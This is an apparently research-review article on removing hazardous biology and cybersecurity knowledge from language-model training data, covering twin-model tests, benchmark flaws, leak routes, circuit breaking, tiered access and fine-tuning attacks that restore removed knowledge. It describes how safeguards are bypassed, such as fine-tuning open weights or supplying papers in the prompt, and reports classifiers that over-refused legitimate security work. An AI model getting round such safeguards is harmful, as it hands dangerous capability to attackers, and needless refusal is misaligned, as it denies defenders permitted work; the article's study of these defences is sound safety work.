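The papers are a poor stand-in for hazardous cyber text. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so a harmless paper on how an operating system schedules its work counts as cybersecurity, while an exploit in a code repository or a hacking tutorial on a web page counts as general text and stays in. They illustrated the effect of removal with a sentence about tricking a machine-learning classifier into giving wrong labels, which has little to do with breaking into a computer. The filtered model became worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify". A model that predicts the wording of security papers badly could still be good at finding flaws in code.

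WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark, would test security knowledge more directly. But its questions are multiple-choice, and a real attack can require many steps of work on unfamiliar software. A low score would show that a model lacks certain facts, though the model might still be able to work them out with a computer and enough attempts.

No published study appears to have compared code models trained with and without attack code. Such a study would need separate scores for writing ordinary programs, fixing flaws, finding flaws and exploiting them. Ideally, a filter would lower only the exploitation score.

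### Weakening cyber skills during training

Anthropic has tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of some of its models, but its release announcements do not describe filtering pretraining text. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other abilities. The announcement does not include the method or the size of the effect.

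Benchmark scores are only weak evidence that Opus 4.7's cybersecurity ability was deliberately reduced. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.7 reportedly scored about ten points below Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected groups. But Mythos Preview is more capable in general, which could explain the gap. The older Opus 4.6, a better comparison, reportedly scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on CyberGym despite being worse at programming. A small deliberate reduction could explain this, but so could ordinary variation between models.

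Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Developers train models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding successful attempts, so this probably means that Anthropic left out certain tasks rather than deleted text. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic describes how it filtered the model's training data only in general terms.

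Opus 5 became much better at cyber tasks anyway, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general capability. Roland and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. Their larger filtered models were better at the removed domains than smaller models were, although they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

Opus 5's improvement was uneven. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, almost level with 80% for Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison. But it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. One would expect this pattern if finding flaws depends mostly on general skill and exploiting them more on specialised training.

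The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in other ways. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes Opus 5's weakness in offensive work only partly to the missing training, and suggests that some tasks benefit from a bigger model. If the missing training explains most of the gap, a developer could limit a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities by choosing training tasks carefully, without removing any text from the corpus.

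### Controlling who can use the knowledge

Developers can let the model learn cybersecurity knowledge and restrict who can use it, instead of filtering it out. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A safeguard based only on the content of requests will therefore refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers. Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers into risk categories and giving each category only to users with suitable verified credentials, such as affiliation with a particular institution.

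Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, is available to groups with access to the cyber-capable model through the Project Glasswing initiative. The general public gets Fable 5, which redirects risky cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also monitors use, keeping business customers' data from both models for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

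These restrictions made the model less useful to defenders. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn says the company was "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate security work could also go to the weaker model. Fortune (2026) reports that some users found the guardrails too strict, particularly for coding and cybersecurity.

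Anthropic loosened the rules about six weeks later, when it released Opus 5. Its new classifiers let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, but block penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic expected the new classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Security professionals in its Cyber Verification Program can use a version with fewer restrictions.

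A training filter could not make this distinction between source code and binaries, because searching either one requires much of the same knowledge. Removing what a model needs to search one would damage its ability to search the other. Programmers have the source code of their own software, while outsiders attacking a commercial product often have only the binary. The rule gives less protection to open-source software, because attackers can read that source code too.

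Access programmes also have drawbacks. A volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program may find it harder to pass vetting than a security company does. Roland and colleagues add that tiered access usually applies to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either every capability or a weaker model for all purposes. Their removable modules would allow finer control, and in one experiment the researchers could restore a removed capability gradually. But Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

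Rathi and Radford suggest combining filtering with restricted access. A developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. It could build the second model at a reasonable cost by training the filtered one further on the removed text, instead of starting from scratch.

### Whether a cyber filter is worth trying

Broadly filtering cybersecurity text out of pretraining data looks like a poor choice for a closed model. Anthropic could correct overly strict classifiers within weeks, but if a data filter removes too much, the developer has to train the model further to restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford generally favour filtering, but they concede that it is hard to do well for dual-use information, where the developer mainly wants to control what the model does for its users.

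The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can bypass the classifiers and the vetting. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM as a promising way to make such models safer. A developer would remove the modules containing knowledge such as cyberattack techniques before publishing the weights. AE Studio has an interest in promoting GRAM, and the experiments on the method measured text prediction, not the ability to carry out attacks.

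Attackers could also restore the missing knowledge more easily than in biology, because defenders have collected thousands of exploits in public databases to test their own systems. An attacker who knows how to fine-tune a model could start with one of those databases.

Some defenders rely on open-weight models because their employers do not let them send source code to an outside company. If a filter made their model worse at recognising flaws, they would have no version for vetted users to apply for instead. A filter that removed only working exploits, malware and operational guides would hinder them much less. It might slow attackers who cannot fine-tune a model themselves, but this benefit would shrink as models become better at working out exploits from ordinary programming knowledge.

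## Testing whether a filtered model lacks the capability

A low score on a hazard test does not show that a filter worked, because the model might have scored just as low without it. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have handled these viruses without the filtering, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

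### Twin models

To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers train two models from scratch, one on the original corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and keep everything else the same. They then test both models on the hazardous domain and on domains the filter was meant to leave intact. The second set of tests matters because a model that is bad at everything will also fail the tests on the hazardous domain.

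Both models also have to train on the same number of tokens. Otherwise, some of the filtered model's lower hazard score would be due to less training overall. This is why O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of their filtered data and Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool.

The matching model trained on unfiltered data has to know something about the target domain, or there is no capability for the filter to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered baseline only until it answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. To reach that score, they put more scientific text into the annealing data than the open recipe they were following called for.

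Twin experiments are expensive. Each of the team's models took about five days to train on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. The team seems to have trained only one model for each version of the filter. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points would differ slightly, so small differences between these twins may not be caused by filtering.

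### Removing the shortcuts from the benchmark

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. A model that knew no biology could therefore seem fairly knowledgeable, which would make a filter that worked perfectly look like it had failed.

To find questions that can be answered from clues in the options, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four options without the question. The models chose the correct option 55%, 51% and 50% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, which the team set aside as shortcut questions. One of these is about the function of an influenza enzyme, and its correct option is the longest and most detailed. The other 868 questions form the "robust" set.

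The robust set still contains some clues to the answers. The published figures imply that the three models chose the correct answer for 34%, 29% and 27% of its 868 questions without seeing the questions. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore score somewhat above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The team's other fix was a cloze test, in which the prompt contains the question but not the answer options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model can't compare the options or rule out the odd one. The format doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the team dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

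Other models also score lower on the repaired tests. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the full benchmark, 65% on the robust set and 46% on the cloze set.

### What the Deep Ignorance models scored

The strong filter used the blocklist at both training stages, while the weak filter let the classifier return some of the flagged annealing documents. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 6.9-billion-parameter models:

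| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| The 1,076 cloze questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
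| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Both filters lowered every hazard score, and both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the cloze test. They also did worse on the shortcut questions, which suggests that spotting a plausible answer takes some familiarity with the subject. On the robust set, they stayed 9 or 10 points above chance. Remaining clues in the questions, general biology knowledge, or text that the filter missed could explain part of this.

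A model that scores at chance may still know some of the answers. With 1,076 questions, sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. A model that knew 29 of the answers and guessed the rest would score 27% on average, which is consistent with the strongly filtered model's result. The score also wouldn't show whether those 29 answers were the most useful to an attacker.

O'Brien and colleagues report no degradation of unrelated capabilities, which is a fair summary for the weak filter. But the strongly filtered model scored half a point lower on the general average and 1.7 points lower on MMLU. Another model whose annealing data went through the blocklist alone lost 1.8 points on MMLU, while the two models whose annealing data also went through the classifier lost at most one point. Using only the blocklist on science-heavy text therefore probably reduces general performance slightly.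 Some of that loss may be in biology and medicine, since MMLU includes several subjects from those fields.

The weakly filtered model's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is probably not a benefit of filtering. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another, so this test seems too unstable to support such a conclusion. (The hazard scores also vary between tables, but by less than one point.)

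One version used the full cascade at both stages, so the classifier could also return flagged documents to the pretraining data. It scored 35.3% on the robust set, 25.7% on the cloze set and 57.4% on the general average. The documents returned to pretraining therefore seem to have made little difference to the hazard scores.

### Ignorance or a poor test-taker

A filtered model could also score badly because the filter removed the exam-style text that teaches models to answer multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after screening the documents with the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format evidently explained little of it.

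The model might also have the knowledge but fail to use it when asked a plain question. The team tried to draw it out by putting 16 solved questions in the prompt and, separately, by automatically searching for a prefix that raised accuracy. The filtered models generally still scored poorly with both methods, especially on the cloze test.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and when the prompt contained solved examples, while filtering did better on the cloze test and, on average, against the automated search. So neither safeguard was clearly stronger against someone who can only send prompts. Fine-tuning is a harder test of whether the knowledge is missing, and the difference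 between the two safeguards was much larger on that test.

### Teaching the model false biology

Adding false information might help more than removing true information. A model that learned a consistent but wrong account of a dangerous subject might mislead an attacker and be harder to correct. In an earlier proof of concept, Anthropic changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents.

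O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology papers in two ways. In the subtle version, it replaced advanced details such as numbers and names with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. In the drastic version, it replaced the hazardous content with misplaced school-level cell biology, making the text close to nonsense. The team then mixed each set into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

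Neither version convincingly improved on filtering alone. In fine-tuning attacks, the models learned the missing material slightly more slowly, but only as measured by the multiple-choice test. In other tests, the false documents made no difference or weakened the models' resistance, and they often raised the filtered models' hazard scores.

The researchers suspect that the false documents raised the models' scores by making the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions, rather than by teaching them true facts. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in the documents, particularly in the subtle version, where Claude had instructions to preserve common knowledge. If the researchers' explanation is right, the experiment is also evidence against the benchmark, since a model can improve its score without learning anything useful to an attacker.

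They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced contradictory errors, so the models had no coherent false account to learn. A more careful set of false documents might work better, but a developer using one would be deliberately training a model to give wrong answers about infectious disease, and some of those answers could reach doctors or students.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

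Chen and colleagues also compared twin models, which they describe only as being of "medium" size. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They report this as a 33% reduction, using a score that corrects for guessing:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

Random guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model's above-chance score is (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67 of the unfiltered model's, a reduction of one-third. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points.

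The absolute drop is only 2.9 points, or about three questions in a hundred. If each model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the unfiltered model's score corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers and the filtered model's to knowing about 8%. The filter had an effect, but the unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove, and the filtered model still had most of it.

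The correction helps compare models that start from different levels. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter left 53% of the advantage on the robust questions and the weak filter left 49%. On the cloze questions, the strong filter left none and the weak filter left 16%. Their filters were therefore more effective than Anthropic's, perhaps because the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Anthropic chose a cautious threshold. The models, corpora and questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which detection method is better.

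The corrected score can make a one-point change in accuracy look like a large reduction when the unfiltered model is barely above chance. The formula also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge scores exactly 25%. If clues in the questions let such a model score 28%, the same two accuracies would mean that Anthropic's filter removed about half of the real knowledge instead of a third.

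For prose and code, which have no right answers to count, Chen and colleagues used perplexity, a measure derived from loss that is lower when the model predicts text better:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raised perplexity on code from 10 to 10.2, the score would be 0.98. As with the accuracy score, 1 means no change.

### Medicine as a safe stand-in

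Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the knowledge to filter out because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Even in medicine, question-based tests were useful only for their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Smaller models did so badly without filtering that the tests could not show whether filtering made them worse.

Medical questions are a fairer test of a loss-masked model than prediction loss on medical text. Loss masking stops the model from training directly on medical tokens, so a high loss on those tokens is almost guaranteed, but it is less obvious that the model will also fail to answer medical questions.

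Before the multiple-choice tests, the researchers trained the models on about 122,000 questions from other subjects. This raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%, which shows how badly a small model can do if it hasn't learned the format. The filtered models then scored close to chance on Indian and American medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering on the American exam and on the medical parts of MMLU. It also slightly reduced scores in biology, the field closest to medicine, but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

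The team also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. According to the main text, models trained with token filtering were 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model and 4 times less coherent and relevant, but the chart caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. Document filtering had a smaller effect. All the models did about equally well on non-medical instructions, although this comparison comes from a single run.

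In its free-response answers, one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Another wrote fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Such answers would be of little use to someone who needed accurate technical help. They are better evidence of missing capability than multiple-choice scores, because the model had to produce the information itself.

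Medicine is a large part of the corpus, and removing it takes away most of the subject's vocabulary along with the facts. A weapons filter would leave in most of biology or chemistry, so a model filtered this way would probably write much more coherently about weapons than a model trained without medical text writes about medicine. Beginners would find the weapons-filtered model's errors harder to notice, and more of its answers might be right.

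### From test questions to real capability

None of these experiments tested whether a filtered model could help someone with a weapons project. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual training in following instructions because their tests used single questions, which a model can answer without being a fluent chatbot or an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, often with software tools). Their models never had to plan an experiment, interpret a failed one, or guide a person through laboratory work.

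Testing those skills would have been pointless at this scale. Comparing a filtered model with its unfiltered twin can only reveal the loss of a capability that the unfiltered model has, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that answers half of the WMDP questions correctly would probably fail any realistic task with or without filtering. Rathi and Radford describe this as a general problem. Existing tests tend either to require capabilities that appear only in large models or to measure knowledge instead of capability.

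It is still reasonable to infer that a model missing relevant facts will be less capable. Someone who doesn't know how a virus behaves will usually be worse at diagnosing a failed experiment with it, and the same is presumably true of a model. How much worse is unknown, and may depend on whether the model reasons well enough to manage without a few facts or could fail for lack of a single detail.

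The questions are imperfect even as tests of knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks and removing unwanted knowledge, reviewed 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP and judged that 20 did not concern dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else should still get many of those 20 right. The paper estimated that such a model would score between 30% and 37% overall, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. The paper's own method lowered a model's score from 58% to 37%, which amounts to removing 64% of the unwanted knowledge if the floor is 25%, or all of it if the floor is 37%. If the biology questions have a similar flaw, a score at chance could mean that a filter removed too much.

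How well filtering works may also depend on how broad the target is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from studies so far that filtering out whole fields of science can provide a durable safeguard, but filtering out niche topics does not. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed more than 8% of all documents, including many about ordinary medicine. A narrower filter would remove less legitimate text, but these results don't show that it would work as well.

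Later experiments have not settled these questions. In 2026, Roland and colleagues trained filtered models of up to 5 billion parameters, but measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could do. No published twin experiment of known size appears to be larger than O'Brien and colleagues'. Results from one model size can also become outdated. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that withholding data delays a capability by a predictable amount, and that progress on the rest of the corpus partly makes up for the withheld text.

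A more informative experiment would compare two models that are identical except for the filtering and large enough that the unfiltered one gives real help. Specialists who didn't help design the filter could write troubleshooting questions, keep them private, and grade the models' free-form answers without knowing which model wrote them. Novices could then attempt computer-based biology tasks with one of the two models, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. If novices with the filtered model did no better than people with only the internet, while novices with the unfiltered model did much better, that would be direct evidence that filtering had removed something an attacker could use.

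## Finding the routes by which hazardous knowledge gets past a filter

If a filtered model does better on a hazard test than its developer expected, the developer has to find out where the knowledge came from. Some of it may come from ordinary documents that the detector scored too low. A detector can also miss a whole category of material that it wasn't trained to handle, and some material reaches the model without going through the filter.

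### Text in other languages

An English keyword list matches almost nothing in a Chinese or Arabic document. It does somewhat better in German or Spanish, where gene names and Latin species names often have the same spelling as in English. A classifier's scores are hard to predict in a language it was not trained on, and it can either miss hazardous text or flag harmless text.

Training only on "English" corpora may not avoid this problem. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that common ones contain a lot of text in other languages. The share can be under 1%, which is within the error rate of good language classifiers, and still amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. The more of a language a model had been trained on, the better it performed in that language. They did not test whether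 a model can answer an English question with a fact it read only in, say, Korean, though this seems plausible for a large model.

In a mostly English corpus, the filter probably misses little hazardous text in other languages. If 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus were in other languages, that would be 500 million tokens. If 1 in 10,000 of those were hazardous, the filter would miss about 50,000 tokens, or roughly eight research papers. It would probably miss more in a multilingual corpus. When Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus training data for chemical names, a third of the hits were in languages other than English.

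To check whether a filter misses more hazardous text in some languages than in others, a developer can translate one set of hazardous test documents into every major language in the corpus and run the filter on each version. The content is the same, so any fall in recall is due to the language. Real web pages are messier than translations, so recall on them would probably be even lower.

### Scans, figures and recordings

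There is very little evidence about hazardous material in media other than text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists filtering across languages and media as an open question, and O'Brien and colleagues studied only text models.

For figures and videos, the developer of a text-only model only needs to filter the words that software extracts from them. Many old technical reports exist only as scans, and character-recognition software is most likely to misspell the rare technical terms that a keyword list searches for. Automatic transcripts of lectures have the same problem. A language model can often infer a misspelled word from its context, so it may learn from a passage that the keyword list missed.

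Models that also train on images can learn hazardous knowledge from a diagram with a harmless caption. A text filter would miss the diagram because it scores only the caption. To catch it, the developer would need a detector that can interpret images, which takes far more computing per item than a keyword search.

Some documents exist both as clean text and as scans, and a developer can compare the filter's scores on the two versions. If the developer stores images separately from the pages they came from, specialists could check whether figures from documents that the filter removed are still in the image dataset.

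### Code, tables and scientific notation

A detector trained on prose can recognize little in computer code, tables of measurements, or strings of letters that represent genes or molecules. Often only a table's title reveals its subject. A filter that discards whole documents will remove the numbers along with the title if it flags either one, but a filter that removes individual tokens might remove the title and leave the numbers.

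A classifier's training examples can also create a gap. O'Brien and colleagues gave their biology classifier documents about offensive cybersecurity and chemistry as examples of text to keep, which was reasonable for a filter that targets only biology. But if another developer reused the classifier as a general hazard filter, it would tend to let hacking text through.

A filter's recall on prose is a poor guide to its recall on notation, so a developer should measure the two separately. Specialised tools can help detect hazardous notation. For example, DNA-synthesis companies compare customers' orders with databases of dangerous sequences, and a developer could check any genetic sequences in the corpus the same way.

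### Short passages inside harmless documents

GPT-2's French is the best-known case of a model learning from fragments that a filter missed. Radford, Wu and colleagues collected about 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, for their 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A blog summary with the same title says that the team filtered out non-English pages but that about 10 megabytes of French remained, which is one part in 4,000 of the text.

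The French text got past the filter because it was inside English pages. One page quoted a politician in French and translated the quotation, and another compared the English and French words for perfume. A filter that classifies whole pages would correctly label both as English.

Many of the French fragments in GPT-2's training data came with a translation, which made them unusually good teaching material. Basic French also depends on common words that recur across many fragments, while a detail about a weapon might appear in only one. GPT-2 therefore shows that a model can learn a general skill from scattered passages, but it is weaker evidence that a model will pick up an isolated fact.

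*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a more controlled experiment, in which the filter was meant to remove Spanish. The researchers trained 64-million-parameter models on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and varied how much of the Spanish the filter missed. The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when the filter missed even a little. But if Spanish made up about half of the corpus, missing 1% of it would leave about 6 million tokens, probably far more than most corpora contain on a narrow weapons topic.

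Developers can test for this kind of leak by placing the same hazardous passage in harmless documents of different lengths and measuring how recall changes. They should also test the finished model with worked examples in the prompt. According to the blog summary, the GPT-2 team got the model to translate by first showing it pairs of matching English and French sentences, so a plain question might have missed the ability.

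### Datasets that arrive later in training

Developers often add specialised data during annealing, and the team that chooses it may not be the team that built the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data shows why this matters. Research papers made up 23% of its tokens, and encyclopedia articles another 7%. One version of their filter used the same classifier threshold at both stages:

| | Pretraining | Annealing |
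|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| Documents | 410 million | 89 million |
| Share of documents removed | 0.94% | 2.02% |
| Documents removed | about 3.9 million | about 1.8 million |

This filter removed 1.8 million documents from the annealing data, which made up only 9% of the training tokens but contained almost a third of all the documents removed. Many of the 1.8 million were probably harmless, but a developer who filtered only the main corpus would have trained on all of them.

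The study does not show how much damage that would do, because every filtered model was trained on filtered data at both stages. Another group could test this with relatively little compute by taking one of the filtered models the team published from the end of the first stage and annealing it on the unfiltered data. This would use about a tenth as many tokens as the first stage.

Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, but they consist largely of questions with clear answers, which may teach more per token than a research paper. A team that collects chemistry tutoring sessions might not know that a filter exists. Even pretraining filters may not cover weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the language model's developers filtered its pretraining data for personal information and sexual content, and that future filtering will include detection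 tailored to individual harms.

The remedy is mostly good record-keeping. A developer can keep a list of every dataset, with the version of the filter that processed it, and refuse to start a training run that includes an unlisted dataset. Running the hazard tests at the end of each stage also helps, because a sudden rise in the score shows which stage to investigate.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

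Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. If those other models were trained on unfiltered data, their text can reintroduce knowledge that the filter removed. The simplest precaution is to run the filter on the generated text too, but this works only as well as the filter does on that style of writing.

The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to teach filtered models false biology using papers rewritten by Claude, an unfiltered model. These papers often raised the filtered models' hazard scores, but the scores cannot show whether true statements survived the rewriting or the models only became better at taking the test.

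Distillation is harder to check. In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token:

distillation loss = −(sum over possible tokens of teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

When a harmless sentence mentions one laboratory method, a student model trained on a teacher model's probabilities also learns which other methods would have been likely there. A filter that scans the sentence would find nothing to remove.

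In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it, so there is no finished dataset to filter beforehand. Beam's developers used this method to combine two teachers, one trained for general capability and one for safety. They trained the safety teacher from Beam's own pretrained model. A developer of a filtered model could train all its teachers from that model's pretrained version. The teachers' knowledge would then come only from data that passed the filter and from later training.

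None of the filtering experiments described so far measured how much hazardous knowledge passes from an unfiltered teacher to a filtered student. Rathi and Radford cite some evidence from the opposite case, 2025 work in which Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Mark, Don't Erase*) distilled new models from a teacher that had undergone unlearning. The students could match a model trained only on harmless data. This suggests that a student learns the knowledge its teacher expresses in its outputs, but not knowledge that remains unexpressed in the teacher's weights. An unfiltered teacher would express much more hazardous knowledge than one that had undergone unlearning.

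A developer could measure how much hazardous knowledge distillation passes on by training two small student models on the same harmless text, one by distillation from a teacher trained on unfiltered data and the other in the ordinary way. If the distilled student predicts hazardous text better, and the two do equally well on other subjects, the extra knowledge probably came from the teacher.

### Documents in the prompt

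A filter cannot affect what a user gives the model after release. The user may paste in a paper, or connect the model to a search tool that finds one.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers that accompany WMDP. Each question had to have a single answer that experts would know, and had to be hard for non-experts unaided but trivial for them with the abstract. The models answered "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

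The filtered and unfiltered models all did well when given the abstract, so the filtered models could evidently still read technical biology and find an answer in it. However, the test was easy by design, and the prompt always contained the right passage. The test does not show whether a filtered model could combine details from ten papers or notice that one of them was wrong. Those tasks may require background knowledge that the filter removed.

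The team then added circuit breaking, the post-training method they had compared with filtering. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, its internal activity. Circuit breaking adds small sets of adjustable weights to some of the layers (6 of 32 in this study) and trains them to reduce a loss with two parts:

circuit-breaking loss = a × (change in activity on harmless text) + b × (similarity between new and old activity on hazardous text)

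The numbers a and b set the balance between the parts. The similarity is 1 if the new activity points in the same direction as the old and 0 if the two are at right angles. Training therefore scrambles the model's handling of hazardous text and leaves its handling of harmless text roughly unchanged. In a variant, the team also disturbed the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted answers, and trained it to resist.

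Filtered models with either version of circuit breaking resisted answering the questions correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt. This makes sense because circuit breaking responds to the topic, whether the information comes from the model's memory or from the prompt. This is a drawback for honest users, who might want a summary of a virology paper. It would also make it less useful to give trusted users a filtered model and a database of dual-use literature, since the model would have trouble using the database.

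No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the passage provides the knowledge that filtering removed. For open-weight models, combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protects mainly against people who do not fine-tune. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends several layers of defence for such models instead of data filtering alone.

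O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can search for hazardous text gains little from the model. This is convincing for questions like the ones in their test, which a non-expert could answer from the abstract, but less so when the answer is spread over many specialist papers.

Rathi and Radford expect a closed developer to have another advantage, because an advanced filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it had not learned, which would give the developer's classifiers more text in which to spot a dangerous request.

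Researchers could extend the twin-model trial with novices to measure how much the model itself contributes. Every group, including one without a model, would get the same papers and answer questions that require using several of them together. If the filtered model helped as much as the unfiltered one, filtering would offer little protection against anyone who already had the papers.

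## Measuring how well filtering withstands fine-tuning

A user who pastes a missing paper into the prompt must do so again in every conversation. Someone with the model's weights can instead restore the knowledge permanently by fine-tuning the model on the missing literature. Tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning or other modification needed to restore that knowledge.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

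Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts about a dangerous subject and the developer suppresses them through unlearning. If the facts are still in the weights, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on 50 of them may recover the other 950 too, because the unlearning probably blocked them all in the same way. A filtered model never learned any of the facts, so fine-tuning it on 50 teaches it only those and whatever it can work out from them. The attacker still has to find text containing the rest.

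O'Brien and colleagues quote an account in which unlearning and similar methods only add a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities. If that is right, even harmless training might remove the wrapper. They tested this by fine-tuning their models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, for about 12,000 steps. (In each step, the training algorithm adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text.) Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' hazard scores did not change. Encyclopedia articles contain little specialised virology, so the knowledge must have already been in the models with circuit breaking before the fine-tuning.

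The argument applies to facts but probably not to tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance, the unfiltered model scored 0.55 for harmful compliance and the filtered model scored 0.56. O'Brien's team suspects that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory method, but not to be rude or compliant.

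### Units, finish lines and bounds

To measure durability, researchers fine-tune the filtered model on text from the target domain, test it at intervals and record how much training it takes to match the unfiltered model. They can express that amount in steps, tokens, computing operations or money. Steps convert into tokens as follows:

tokens = steps × sequences per step × tokens per sequence

Steps are the least reliable unit because the amount of text per step varies widely. O'Brien and colleagues list earlier attacks in which Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples per step. Tamirisa and colleagues may therefore have used about 20 times as much data in a sixth of the steps.

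The result also depends on which unfiltered model is the baseline. Fine-tuning on virology papers would also improve the unfiltered model, so a filtered model that matches the original unfiltered model after fine-tuning may still be behind an unfiltered model with the same extra training. Comparing against the original shows whether the attacker has recovered what the filter withheld, while comparing against the fine-tuned version shows whether the filter still puts the attacker at a disadvantage.

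No experiment can test every attack, so the results give bounds:

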